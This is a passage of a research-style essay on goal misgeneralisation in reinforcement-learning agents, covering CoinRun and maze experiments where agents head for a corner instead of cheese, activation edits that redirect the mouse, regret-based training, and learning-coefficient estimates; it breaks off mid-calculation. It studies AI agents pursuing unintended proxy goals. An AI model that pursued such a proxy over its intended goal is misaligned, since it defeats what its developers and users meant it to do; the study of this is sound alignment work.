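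The corner is easy to describe in a language of coordinates. The mazes lie on a grid of 25 by 25 squares, so specifying one square takes log₂ 625, or about 9.3 bits. The cheese has no fixed coordinates, so it has to be defined by its appearance, with a rule such as "the square that is this shade of yellow". An exact shade in the usual 24-bit colour format alone takes more than twice as many bits as the corner. A cruder rule might use only 3 bits for colour, recording whether the red, green and blue values are each high or low. Which goal had the shorter description would then depend on the length of the rest of the rule.

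In a language of named objects, the cheese goal has the shorter description. At 4 bits per word, "reach cheese" takes 8 bits and "reach top right corner" takes 16, which gives odds of 256 to 1 that the mouse will go for the cheese. Shortening the second description to "reach corner" still leaves it 2 bits longer, because it must specify which of the maze's four corners is meant. The odds are then 4 to 1 in favour of the cheese.

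In a separate gridworld calculation, Langosco and colleagues give equal prior weight to every accessible square and to "wherever the goal is", so the descriptions of a fixed place and a movable object have the same length.

Someone who chose before the test to describe the goals in plain English would have made the wrong prediction, while someone who chose coordinates and exact colours would have been right. Both choices are reasonable, so the length of the goal description alone can't predict which goal the agent pursues here, just as it couldn't in CoinRun.

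### What the network has to encode

The agent's network is mostly convolutional, meaning it slides small filters across the picture and applies the same weights at every position. Detecting an object therefore takes few weights. A square of the maze is about 2.6 pixels wide, so a filter covering 3 by 3 pixels in three colours, with 27 weights, could respond to the cheese anywhere in the maze.

A place is harder for a convolutional filter to pick out, because the filter responds to a pattern the same way wherever it appears. But the layers after the convolutions have separate weights for different parts of the picture, so if the corner always appeared in the same part, those layers could steer the mouse there without recognising anything.

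The top-right corner of the maze may not always appear in the same part of the picture. Mazes vary in size, and the game pads the smaller ones to fill the grid. If all the padding goes on the left and at the bottom, the corner stays in place. If some goes above or to the right, the corner moves as the size changes, and the network has to locate it from the walls, which may be no easier than spotting the cheese. Mini and colleagues edited mazes so that the highest reachable point at the top right was further up, which suggests that at least some mazes have padding above them.

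Abdel Sadek and colleagues removed both difficulties in their version. Their mazes were all the same size, so the corner never moved. Their network received a set of yes-or-no grids instead of a picture, and one grid marked the cheese, so the network didn't have to learn what cheese looks like. Their agents still went to the corner, which means that difficulty recognising the cheese isn't needed to explain the result.

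The route-finder is a more likely source of the difference. A general route-finder accepts any target, but an agent that has only ever gone to one corner needs only a route-finder with that corner built in. One way to gauge the saving is to picture a loop-free maze with an arrow on every square, pointing along the route to the corner. If the target becomes cheese somewhere else in the maze, only the arrows on the route between the corner and the cheese change, because from every other square the first step toward either target is the same.

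A cheese-seeking policy can therefore be written as the corner-seeking policy plus a correction that depends on where the cheese is. Training with the cheese in the corner never requires the correction. By this count, corner-seeking has the shorter description, and the agent did go to the corner. The CoinRun ranking was similar, since fetching a moved coin required the go-right rule plus something more. This argument has the same weakness, because it was also made after the result was known.

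A second maze game in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' paper partly tests whether the built-in corner is what makes the corner habit hard to break. In most training levels, the cheese sits on a dish on a random square. In test levels the two are apart, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. An agent trained on this game has to find its way to any square, whether it is pursuing the cheese or the dish. If the built-in corner is the cause, a dish habit should be easier to break.

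In the dish game, ordinary training, which draws levels from a fixed distribution, produced agents that fetched the cheese once the cheese and dish were apart in about 1% of training levels. In the corner game, the cheese had to be away from the corner in about 10% of levels. These thresholds are rough, and the games differ in other ways, but the direction of the difference fits the idea that the corner-seeker lacks a general route-finder.

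In the dish game, too, the wording of a goal may matter little. "Reach dish" and "reach cheese" are equally long, but in the main version the network received six grids marking the dish and only one marking the cheese. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues cut the dish to a single grid, ordinary training was fairly good at producing cheese-seekers even when levels that separated the two were rare. Extra dish grids made it significantly more likely to produce dish-seekers. These grids made the dish more prominent in the network's input without changing either goal.

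### Moving the cheese away from the corner

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a square region in the top-right corner of the maze. They varied the region's side from 1 square, which fixes the cheese in the corner, to 16. Agents trained with larger regions did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. The researchers found this "somewhat surprising" because the corner was no longer a perfect guide to the cheese.

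With a 10 by 10 region, the corner was a very poor guide to the cheese's exact square. If half of the region's 100 squares are open, the cheese is in the corner in only about one level in 50, so a mouse that went to the corner and waited there would get almost no reward. The agents trained on larger regions must have learned to find the cheese, at least within the region.

A pull towards the corner persisted when the cheese was somewhere else, and training did nothing to discourage it. A policy that fetches the cheese when it is near the corner, and otherwise goes to the corner, earns full reward on every training level. So does a policy that always fetches the cheese, which has a shorter description. Agents that behave anything like the first policy are hard to reconcile with the idea that training picks the shortest goal.

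Mini and colleagues studied fifteen of these networks, one for each region size from 1 to 15. The networks for sizes 1 and 2 did not pursue cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 squares. For each of the other thirteen, they fitted a statistical model to about 550 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separated. In all thirteen models, including the one for size 15, the mouse was less likely to reach the cheese the further the cheese lay from the top-right corner, after allowing for the cheese's distance from the point where the routes split. Each size had only one network, so it's impossible to separate the effect of a slightly larger region from chance differences between training seeds.

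### Does a smaller gap take less evidence to close?

A commenter on an online post about the experiments objected to Koch and colleagues' explanation in terms of simple actions, arguing that getting to a corner is far more complex than always moving right. The mouse often has to go left or down to get around a wall. The later version of the paper distinguishes the two, calling the corner a location proxy and moving right a directional proxy.

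The commenter suggested that the important factor is how much longer the intended goal's description is than the proxy's, and that a smaller gap might need fewer counterexamples to correct. In CoinRun, the gap is a whole coin-seeking routine. In the maze, if both goals use a general route-finder, the gap is only the difference in length between specifying a corner and specifying cheese, so the maze agent should be easier to correct.

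The maze agents' reliance on location appears to have been harder to change than the CoinRun agents'. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels was enough to change what the agents mostly did, whereas the maze agents relied on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. But the CoinRun experiment varied how often the coin moved, while the maze experiment varied how far the cheese could move. A moved coin could land anywhere, so the CoinRun agent trained on some levels just like those in the test. A maze agent trained with a small region never saw cheese far from the corner in a large maze. A region of a given size also covers more of a smaller maze, and one of side 5 covers all of a 5 by 5 maze.

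CoinRun offers closer comparisons for both distance and frequency. For distance, Shah and colleagues spread the coin over the last 20% of each CoinRun level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere. A 5 by 5 region spans 20% of the width and height of the largest mazes, yet the network trained with cheese in that region still often heads for the corner. For frequency, Abdel Sadek and colleagues' figure for the corner game is about 10%, while the figure for CoinRun is 2%. Neither comparison is exact, because the algorithms, networks or inputs differ in each pair, but both suggest that the habit of heading for the corner is harder to train away than the corresponding habit in CoinRun.

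This counts against the commenter's suggestion if the gap in description length is as small as it looks in the maze. If the corner-seeker has no general route-finder, the gap may be much larger, and the suggestion could still hold. The problem is that we would then be judging the length of the agent's goal by how hard the agent was to correct.

There is also reason to doubt that these percentages measure description length at all. If each level with a moved target provides one bit of evidence against the proxy, an ideal reasoner using the odds formula would abandon an 8-bit preference for the proxy after about 8 such levels. In CoinRun, 2% of the 100,000 training levels is 2,000 levels, far more than 8.

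Abdel Sadek and colleagues found more direct evidence by changing the training method. Some of their methods store the levels on which the agent seems to fall furthest short of the best possible score, and train on those more often. When only 1% of the levels supplied had the cheese placed at random, ordinary training still produced agents that went to the corner, but all of these methods produced agents that went to the cheese. The descriptions of the two goals were the same length as before, but the agents had practiced more on levels where going to the corner failed.

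The amount of useful practice might also explain why the maze takes more varied training than CoinRun. An agent that runs right still hits many randomly placed coins, so training can reinforce many rewarded runs. A mouse that has settled in the corner earns nothing until it happens to wander to the cheese. Nobody has tested this explanation across the two games.

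## Maze with the cheese near the corner: an agent that does both

Researchers have studied one of these maze agents far more closely than the rest. Langosco and colleagues trained it with the cheese on a random open square in the top-right 5 by 5 squares of each maze. When the cheese can be anywhere, the agent goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others. Mini and colleagues chose to study it in detail because it sometimes pursues the wrong goal and because its network, with 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, is large enough to be hard to understand.

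Too little training can't explain this, because Mini and colleagues showed in a discussion of their first write-up that the mouse reaches the cheese essentially every time when the cheese is in the region used in training. Outside that region, the mouse's choices can look odd. In one maze, it detours four squares for cheese near the corner, but in another it won't go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. In a third, it heads for the corner from a square only three north of the cheese. In a few mazes, it goes to neither and settles elsewhere on the right-hand side.

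In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) examined a pretrained network from the same set of experiments and found that it still headed for the top right corner when they removed the cheese. In the maze they used, it moved up with a probability of over 80%. To check whether it had merely learned to go up, they gave it a choice between going up and going left, where left brought it closer to its goal. It went left with a probability of 96%. The agent therefore seems to be heading for a place, unlike the CoinRun actor, which kept moving in one direction.

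The mouse may also treat the corner as a stop on the way to the cheese. If so, a mouse already in the corner should head for the cheese. When Trim and Grayston tested this, the mouse moved down with a probability of about 51%, and left, towards the cheese, with a probability of less than 10%. Each of these tests used a single maze, which is enough to rule out the simplest version of an explanation but not to show how the agent usually behaves.

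### Predicting the choice

In many mazes, the cheese is on the way to the corner, so the mouse doesn't have to choose between them. In the others, the routes to the cheese and the corner separate at a square that Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes, then discarded those without a decision square and those with the cheese in the top-right 5 by 5 squares, which left 5,239.

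The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of the mazes, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. This figure overstates how strongly the agent pursues cheese in large mazes, because the mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25, and in a 7 by 7 maze even cheese outside the training region is close to the corner.

Three distances help to predict what the mouse does:

- a, the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square
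- b, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese
- c, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese

Mini and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of these distances into a probability. Their fit was

log-odds of reaching the cheese = 1.355 − 1.405a − 0.577b − 0.516c

and it predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes that they had held back from the fitting, averaged over ten random splits of the data.

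The sizes of the coefficients suggest that the researchers rescaled each distance to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the distances were instead measured in maze squares, the formula would imply the mouse almost never fetches cheese ten squares from the corner. With rescaled distances, the mouse has about an 80% chance of reaching the cheese when all three distances are average. Moving the cheese one standard deviation further from the corner, with the other distances unchanged, cuts this to about 49%. The researchers warn against relying on the coefficients' exact sizes and put more weight on their signs, which stayed negative for these three distances in all 2,000 repeated fits.

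The distance between the cheese and the corner matters most. Leaving it out of the regression lowers the accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other two variables lowers it by less than 1 percentage point. A separate comparison also provides evidence that the number of steps matters. Among mazes with the same straight-line distances, the mouse was far less likely to go for the cheese when the walk to it was longer.

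The effect of the third distance is the most doubtful. It is also the most interesting theoretically, because the group had privately predicted it from shard theory before they looked. Shard theory is the view that training leaves an agent with several goals, each active in situations like those where the agent was rewarded. A mouse that maximised discounted reward would care how many steps away the cheese was, but not how close it looked. In a second batch of mazes, though, including this distance did not improve some of the fits. It also had no effect in three of the thirteen networks trained with regions of side 3 to 15, and the opposite effect in one.

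The case against a mouse that only weighs up steps doesn't have to depend on this third distance. If the mouse gave the cheese and the corner fixed values and discounted each by the number of steps needed to reach it, a more distant corner would make the cheese relatively more attractive. The first write-up by Mini and colleagues reported this effect for a fourth distance, from the decision square to the corner. A commenter thought the effect natural, since a long walk to the corner should put the mouse off too. The group suspected a statistical artefact, because the distances are correlated with one another, and later dropped the fourth distance.

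Even if that fourth effect is real, it doesn't explain the strongest one. Cheese far from the corner attracts the mouse less, even when the mouse doesn't have to walk farther to reach it. A fixed value for cheese can't produce this effect. A single goal could still fit if it made the value of cheese depend on its location, but the formula for that goal would be longer than "reach cheese".

Averaging over many mazes can hide this kind of dependence. Brown and Young measured each agent's preference between two objects over 100 mazes, and fitted one score per object for each agent. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit them. The same averaging would give the 5 by 5 mouse a stable preference for cheese, even though its behavior in any one maze depends heavily on where the cheese is.

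### Counting the exceptions

One way to compare "seeks cheese" with an account that includes the distances is by description length. Each account predicts what the mouse will do in every maze. Its total length is the length of the account itself plus the length of a list of the mazes where its prediction is wrong.

If an account is wrong in a fraction e of mazes, an efficient code needs on average

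H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

bits per maze to record whether the prediction was right. "Seeks cheese" is wrong in 28.6% of mazes, which takes 0.864 bits per maze, or about 4,320 bits for 5,000 mazes. The rule with three distances is wrong in 17.6%, which takes 0.671 bits per maze, or about 3,360 bits. The same calculation for two other fits by Mini and colleagues gives the following:

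| Account of the mouse | Accuracy | Bits to record exceptions in 5,000 mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 71.4% | 4,320 |
| Depends on the distance from cheese to corner | 77.3% | 3,860 |
| Depends on three distances | 82.4% | 3,360 |
| Depends on six distances | 84.1% | 3,160 |

The rule with three distances saves about 960 bits, but it takes more bits to state. At 4 bits a word, "seeks cheese" takes 8 bits. Explaining the rule might take 100 words, or 400 bits, plus another 40 bits to give its four numbers to reasonable precision. The totals are then about 4,330 bits for "seeks cheese" and 3,800 for the conditional goal, so the conditional goal gives a shorter description of the behaviour even though it takes longer to state.

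This calculation assumes that errors are independent across mazes and equally likely in each one. If errors cluster in mazes of a particular kind, a better code could record them in fewer bits. The regression also gives a probability for each maze. If those probabilities are reliable, a code that used them would be shorter than one that treats each prediction as a yes or no.

Which description is shorter also depends on the number of mazes. The rule takes about 430 more bits to state but saves about 0.19 bits per maze, so it gives a shorter total description only after roughly 2,250 mazes. Someone who had seen the mouse in only a hundred mazes would get a shorter description by saying that it seeks cheese and listing the exceptions.

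More importantly, all the exceptions come from after the shift. In training, the mouse reached the cheese practically every time, so there were almost no exceptions to either description, and "seeks cheese" was shorter by about 430 bits. An observer who trusted the shorter description then would have predicted that the mouse would keep seeking cheese wherever the cheese was. The conditional goal becomes the better description only after we have seen the behaviour we wanted to predict. The rule also applies to mazes of the same kind that were held back from the fitting, but the researchers chose its distances after watching the agent in such mazes.

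The shortest description of an agent's behaviour may not show how the agent works, because a description can compress behaviour well by using correlations that play no part in producing it. In the last row of the table, adding three more distances to the rule would take perhaps 100 bits and save about 200. Mini and colleagues still left them out because the signs of their coefficients flipped from one fit to another, which suggested that these distances didn't really influence the mouse.

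### Where the network represents the cheese

To find out what does produce the behaviour, Mini and colleagues looked at the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way from a picture to an action. Unlike the network's parameters, these change with every picture. About halfway through, the network has 32,768 activations in 128 channels. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid laid out like the picture of the maze, so activations in the top left of the grid depend mostly on what is in the top left of the picture.

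The researchers inspected the channels by eye and found 11 that tracked the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high activations in these channels moved with it. They then tested whether the channels affect behaviour through the cheese's location. They ran the network on a second maze, copied the activations of the 11 channels into a run on the first maze, and let the network finish its computation. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying their activations should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes.

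Across 200 mazes, copying from a maze with the cheese somewhere else changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when copying from a maze with the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect the choice mostly through the cheese's location, but they must also carry other information that matters a little.

A second test gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, copying changed the action probabilities by 1.26% when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. For 11 other channels picked at random, the changes were 0.54% and 0.60%. Averaging over all squares probably understates the effect, because on most squares the next move is the same whichever target the mouse is heading for. The researchers may also have picked channels that have large effects of every kind, which would explain why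 copying changed behaviour noticeably even when the cheese's location was the same.

In one experiment, the researchers changed only one activation in channel 55, one of the 11 channels, setting it to +5.5. The mouse then often went to the place in the maze corresponding to that activation and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted each open square in turn. They scored each target by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the direct route to it. In 13 by 13 mazes, the score averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. Placing real cheese on the target worked even better, so other parts of the network must also respond to the cheese's location.

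The edits worked less well the further the target was from the route between the start and the top-right corner. Copying activations from other mazes gave similar results. If the other maze had cheese near the corner, the mouse tended to go to the cheese's position in that maze. If the cheese was in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top right instead, ignoring a false signal of distant cheese much as it ignores real distant cheese. This suggests that the preference for cheese near the corner takes effect later in the network than these channels.

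The cheese and the corner also seem to influence the mouse partly separately. The researchers recorded how the activations in this layer differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference throughout a run made the mouse much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square, but adding it had no effect. They also calculated a difference for the corner by editing the maze so that its top right extended higher. Adding the corner difference made the mouse more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it didn't make the mouse less likely to do so. Subtracting the cheese difference while adding the corner difference produced both effects.

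Subtracting the cheese difference made the mouse less likely to turn towards the cheese, which shows that it had some tendency to pursue cheese. The behavioural figures alone left this in doubt, because a wandering mouse could reach some of the cheese by accident, as the CoinRun agents reached some of their coins.

### Belief or desire

Mini and colleagues described channel 55 as part of the mouse's motivation to seek cheese. A reader of their first write-up asked why the channel shouldn't simply encode the mouse's belief about where the cheese is. When the cheese moves, an agent should change that belief but keep the same goal.

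The researchers answered that the channels seem to feed separate computations, each of which encourages the mouse to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. They also said that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation attracts the mouse to a spot that coincides with the cheese, and that any motivation will therefore turn out to consist of simple operations that don't look like motivations by themselves. The reader accepted this last point but doubted that changing beliefs would reliably control a more capable agent, because the effects on a complicated plan would be hard to predict.

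The experiments with the cheese difference support the reader's interpretation, at least for this layer. Subtracting the difference often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, though in some mazes the mouse behaved differently in the two cases. Subtracting it also worked in other mazes if their cheese was within about two squares of the original position. Adding it did nothing, which makes sense if the signal means "there is cheese here" and the mouse can already see the cheese. If the signal set how much the mouse valued cheese, adding more of it should have made the mouse keener.

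Changing a location signal would redirect the mouse whether it always seeks cheese or seeks it only under certain conditions, so we can't use the 11 channels to determine how long a description of its goal should be. For that, we would need to know how the later layers use the location.

### Channels that push up or right

A later forum study of the same network found channels in its last convolutional layer, one of those later stages, that seem to correspond to directions of movement. The activations in one channel have a large sum when the route to the cheese leads up, and those in another when it leads right.

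The study tested the "up" channel at decision squares in 25 by 25 mazes. When the channel's total was above 30 and the cheese was in the training region, the cheese was almost always up, and the mouse went up. When the total was equally high but the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, even though this usually took it away from the cheese. The last layers were using the channel as they had in training, but the channel now often pointed along the route to the corner.

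To check that the channel was influencing the mouse, the study's author set it to zero in 1,000 mazes of 15 by 15 squares with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse then found the cheese in 52% of the mazes, up from 40%. This shows that the channel affects behaviour, but reaching the bottom-right corner rarely requires much upward movement, so weakening almost any upward push might help.

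The study's hypothesis is that many such channels each favor a move, some along the route to the cheese and some along the route to the corner, and that the last layers add up these effects. The mouse then makes the move with the greatest total. If this is right, the network may never select a goal and then plan a route to it. "Seeks cheese when it is near the corner" would summarize the usual result of this addition, but the network might not contain that rule anywhere.

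The author also offered an explanation, which they called a wild guess. The mouse may have learned to go to the corner before it learned to go to the cheese, and training may have ended before the earlier habit disappeared. Brown and Young found a similar pattern in agents trained on two targets, one after the other. If the second target shared a feature with the first, such as its colour, the agents came to value that feature more strongly. They valued the second target's new feature much less than if the two targets had nothing in common.

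In the maze, closeness to the corner could be the shared feature, and the appearance of the cheese could be the new one. A mouse that had already learned to head for the top right would end every level close to the cheese, and would need to pay only a little attention to the cheese to reach it. But the comparison is loose, because this agent had a single stage of training and its reward never changed. Testing copies of the network saved at different points in training would show whether the agent learned to head for the corner first.

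### Does inductive bias only break ties?

In a comment under the group's first write-up, Alex Turner, who supervised the project, used this agent to argue against a common view of training. On this view, training selects for policies that maximise reward, and inductive bias only breaks ties among them.

He first argues that the picture makes the wrong prediction. If earning reward came strictly first, training with the cheese anywhere in the 5 by 5 region should have produced a mouse that always goes to the cheese, because going to the corner often earns nothing. The trained mouse doesn't reliably go to the cheese or the corner.

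Second, Turner questions what people mean when they say the agent learned to go to the region: "Go to the top right 5x5… and then what?" Reaching the region isn't enough to reach the cheese, so this goal doesn't maximise reward in training and can't be one of the tied goals. He concludes that the network learned several goals that take effect in different situations, and that some of them would not maximise reward if the mouse pursued them alone.

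A rough calculation shows that the corner goal fits training much worse than the cheese goal. Suppose about 15 of the region's 25 squares are open. In all but the smallest mazes, a mouse heading for the corner has to cross at least five of them, counting the corner itself, so it would run into the cheese in at least a third of levels. If it then stayed in the corner, it could miss the cheese in up to two-thirds of levels. In CoinRun, training mostly corrected a policy that missed less than 1% of the available coins, so training in the maze is very unlikely to have left such a large loss uncorrected.

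Turner accepts the tie-breaker account when the cheese is always on the corner square. He objects to it only when the cheese is placed within a larger region.

Another commenter questioned whether anyone holds the view Turner was attacking. They argued that if training put reward first and used inductive bias only to break ties, it would nearly always produce a network that memorised its training data, and they had never seen anyone predict that. They thought inductive bias clearly does more than break ties. This objection leaves Turner's evidence intact but makes it less surprising.

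Turner's first point also allows for a different kind of tie, because always fetching the cheese and fetching it only near the corner both earn full reward on the training levels. The trained agent earned practically full reward in training, so its behaviour there doesn't show that training favoured anything over reward. Inductive bias may still have broken a tie, but the tie would be between whole policies, one of which combines two goals. The agent's behaviour contradicts the assumption that the tied candidates are all single goals that can be described in a few words.

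If we count the planner, the combined policy may not be longer than one that seeks cheese everywhere. A route-finder for the corner needs correcting only between the corner and the cheese, which is usually a short stretch when the cheese is in the 5 by 5 region. A network can therefore do well in training with small corrections near the end, while a policy that seeks cheese everywhere needs corrections that work across the whole maze. This would also explain why the mouse is more likely to fetch cheese that is close to the corner and to the decision square, since training required corrections there.

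Under the scoring rules, an agent that mixes two goals counts neither for nor against the shorter description. If the conditional goal is added to the list of candidates, the prediction from goal length alone fails, because "reach cheese" is much shorter and fits the training levels just as well. Adding it is only partly hindsight, since Mini and colleagues report that forecasters expected this network not to have learned a single wrong goal. But expecting a mixture is much easier than saying which mixture, and the rule that predicts the mouse's choices 82.4% of the time came from watching it choose.

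## Mixing corner and random levels: simplicity measured in the network

If training chooses between whole policies rather than short statements of a goal, the relevant length is that of the policy as the network encodes it. Elliott and colleagues estimated this length for agents in a simplified version of Cheese in the Corner, the maze game that Abdel Sadek and colleagues built. Both versions place the cheese on a random square in some share of the training levels and in the top-left corner in the rest. When the share of random levels is zero, "reach the cheese" and "reach the corner" are exactly tied. Raising the share gradually breaks the tie, so researchers can measure how much reward an agent must lose by pursuing the corner before training overcomes a preference for it.

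### Levels that separate the two goals

The original game has a grid of 13 by 13 squares, and each square has a 25% chance of being a wall. The mouse earns 1 point if it reaches the cheese within 128 moves.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level "possibly C-distinguishing" if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible return for the true goal. When C is zero, every level is either distinguishing or non-distinguishing. The word "possibly" covers cases where the cheese lies on one of several shortest routes to the corner, so training on that level penalises only the corner-seeking mice that take a route without the cheese.

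Moving the cheese away from the corner usually makes a level distinguishing, but in about 7% of the random levels, walls seal the cheese off from the mouse. Every policy scores zero on those levels, so they give no information about which goal to pursue.

Agents trained for 200 million steps on mixes with between 0.001% and 10% random levels, on corner levels alone, or on random levels alone. Under ordinary training, agents kept going to the corner until random levels made up about 10% of the mix. At 1%, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, and ordinary training did not correct this. The agents that missed the cheese still reached the corner in the test levels and did well when the cheese was there, so they were still competent.

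The change from corner to cheese was gradual. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested one agent from each training set-up, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and placing the cheese in 122 different squares. Agents trained on a larger share of random levels tended to reach the cheese in more of these squares, but some still failed when it was in certain squares. Like the mouse trained with cheese near the corner, an agent between the two extremes has no single goal that explains everything it does.

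### Choosing levels by regret

A policy's regret is the best possible average return minus the return the policy gets. The objective in ordinary training is low average regret over a fixed mixture of levels, while in minimax-regret training it is low regret on whatever mixture is worst for the agent.

This rules out the case their earlier theorem allowed, where an agent ignores rare levels and is still almost optimal. Because the agent sees the whole level, some policy is optimal on every level and has a worst-case regret of zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of zero therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 on any mixture of levels, including the one it meets in deployment.

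The methods described earlier approximate this by replaying stored levels on which the agent's estimated regret is high. The simpler method can only reuse levels that have already appeared in the training mixture. A more advanced method also makes edited copies of them, for example by adding walls or moving the mouse's starting square.

All of these methods worked with 1% random levels, and some needed fewer. The strongest combination made edited copies of levels and used a shortest-path algorithm to calculate each level's best possible return exactly. It worked at every nonzero share of random levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried, down to one in 100,000. When they also let the edits move the cheese, the agents learned to fetch it even with no random levels in the original mixture, but the edits were then supplying the missing levels.

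Choosing levels where the agent scores badly doesn't have the same effect. In a separate experiment, a program that chose levels this way filled about 80% of its store with mazes where the cheese was out of reach, and the agents learned very little. Choosing levels by regret avoids this because no agent can score above zero in such a maze, so the regret is zero.

The guarantee holds whichever goal is simpler, because it bounds the loss for every possible agent. Predicting what ordinary training does with rare levels, however, requires some measure of how much lost reward a given gain in simplicity can offset.

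### Adding complexity to regret

Elliott and colleagues derive an exchange rate for an idealised learner. Their formula uses each policy's regret on the training mixture, G, and its local learning coefficient (LLC), λ.

The LLC is the exponent λ in a formula relating volume to regret. As ε shrinks, the volume of nearby parameter settings whose regret is within ε of the solution's own shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ. If regret grows with the square of the distance from the surface or line of solutions in the earlier three-parameter example, these settings lie within a distance of about √ε. They form a slab around the surface, with volume proportional to ε^(1/2), so its λ is 1/2. They form a cylinder around the line, with volume proportional to ε, so its λ is 1. The surface is the simpler solution because its λ is lower.

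The idealised learner gives every setting a weight, which after n episodes is roughly its starting weight times e^(−nG). The actual formula uses an estimate of G from the n episodes. The learner favours the region with the greatest total weight.

The total for a region follows from the volume rule. Settings whose regret is within about 1/n of the best in the region keep most of their weight, about e^(−nG) each, while worse settings lose theirs. The volume of the good settings is about (1/n)^λ, so the region's total weight is about e^(−nG) × n^(−λ). The free energy is minus the natural logarithm of this total:

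F = nG + λ log n

The learner favours the region with the lowest F. The regret term in F grows in proportion to n, while the complexity term grows only with the logarithm of n. A simple policy with some regret can therefore have the lowest F when n is small but not when n is large.

### When the preference switches

Suppose policy 1 is simpler and policy 2 earns more reward. Write δG for policy 1's extra regret and δλ for policy 2's extra LLC. The two free energies are equal when

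n δG = δλ log n

so the critical number of episodes, n*, satisfies

n* / log n* = δλ / δG

If δλ is 10 and δG is 0.01, the right-hand side is 1,000 and n* is about 9,100. After 5,000 episodes, policy 1's extra regret totals 50 and its advantage from lower complexity is 85, so it is still favored. After 20,000 episodes, the extra regret totals 200 and the complexity advantage is only 99, so policy 1 is no longer favored.

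The switch is abrupt because the free energy is a logarithm. The learner favors policy 1 by odds of about 3 to 1 at 9,000 episodes, and policy 2 by about 5 to 1 at 9,300. These odds are illustrative, since the formula leaves out smaller terms that can shift them.

A smaller reward difference delays the switch. If δG is 0.001 instead of 0.01, n* rises to about 117,000. At an exact tie, δG is zero and the switch never happens. The difference in free energy is then δλ log n, so the formula favours the policy with the lower λ at every n, by odds of n^δλ to 1.

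These odds keep growing even though no training level separates the two policies. With more episodes, the parameters must fit the training behaviour more closely, and the simpler policy has more parameter settings that do. With a δλ of 10, the odds after 1,000 episodes are 10^30 to 1. Under the simplicity prior from earlier, the same odds would require a difference of about 100 bits.

The formula is also easier to justify at a tie. Elliott and colleagues assume that no episode can earn more than the best expected return from its starting position, which is true in the corner game. Under that assumption, the formula applies to any policy with the lowest possible regret, and at an exact tie both policies have it. For a policy that has the lowest regret only among nearby policies, such as a corner-seeker when some levels place the cheese randomly, an extra condition has to be checked.

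### From "up or left" to "straight to the cheese"

To see whether real training behaves similarly, Elliott and colleagues removed the inner walls, leaving an open grid of 11 by 11 squares. The mouse and the cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, so they could calculate each policy's regret exactly. The network has an actor but no critic, so it can't have the conflict between the two that was seen in CoinRun.

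Their agents mostly went through stages, with long periods of steady regret separated by fairly sudden drops. In the first stage, the mouse moves up or left with equal probability, wherever it and the cheese are. In the next, it takes a shortest route to the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can. Finally, it goes straight to the cheese. The researchers estimated the LLC at several points in each stage for 25 seeds, all trained with 60% random levels and a discount of 0.98 per step:

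| What the mouse does | Mean LLC | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Moves up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| Heads for the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Goes straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

The estimate jumped each time regret fell, as the researchers had predicted. Another rough measure of a network's complexity, the overall size of its parameters, rose steadily throughout training, without jumps.

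The order of the LLC estimates is more trustworthy than their individual values. To estimate the LLC, the researchers let the parameters drift randomly around the trained values, averaged the resulting rise in regret and multiplied it by 1,000. An estimate of 329 therefore means that regret rose by about a third of a point on average, in a game where a level is worth at most 1 point. Many of the sampled networks must have played noticeably worse than the original, although the LLC is supposed to describe parameter settings that perform nearly as well. The researchers also note that the sampling method probably has a bias of unknown size.

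Another worry is that the LLC estimate might only reflect regret, since the performance of a policy that already plays badly drops less when its parameters drift. The researchers ruled out a linear relationship between the two, using the 23 runs in which they detected all three stages (p ≈ 0.0001), but a curved relationship remains possible.

### Does the formula predict the timing?

Varying the discount provides a check that doesn't depend on the LLC estimates. On levels with the cheese in the corner, a mouse that moves up or left at random eventually reaches it, but wastes moves pushing against the edge of the grid. Each wasted move reduces the reward by about 3% when the discount is 0.97, but only 1% when it is 0.99. The formula therefore predicts that agents will reach the corner stage later at 0.99, because doing so gains them less reward. Real agents did take longer at higher discounts.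 At 0.99, with 60% or 70% random levels, they skipped the corner stage and went directly from random moves to seeking the cheese.

In the equation Elliott and colleagues fitted to their runs, each extra 10 percentage points of random levels delays the agent's move from the first stage to the corner stage by about 69 updates. They reason that a larger share should make this move happen sooner, because it gives the agent more incentive to stop moving at random. Something about gradient training, perhaps noisier feedback about which moves help, seems to matter more than the incentive.

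We can also use the measured LLCs to estimate when the idealised learner would stop favouring the corner. The difference between the last two stages, δλ, is about 202. In the open grid, the corner policy picks up the cheese in only 29% of random levels, those where the cheese isn't below the mouse or to its right. With a discount of 0.98, this costs it about 0.62 points per random level compared with going straight to the cheese. Multiplying by the share of random levels gives δG, and the formula gives n*:

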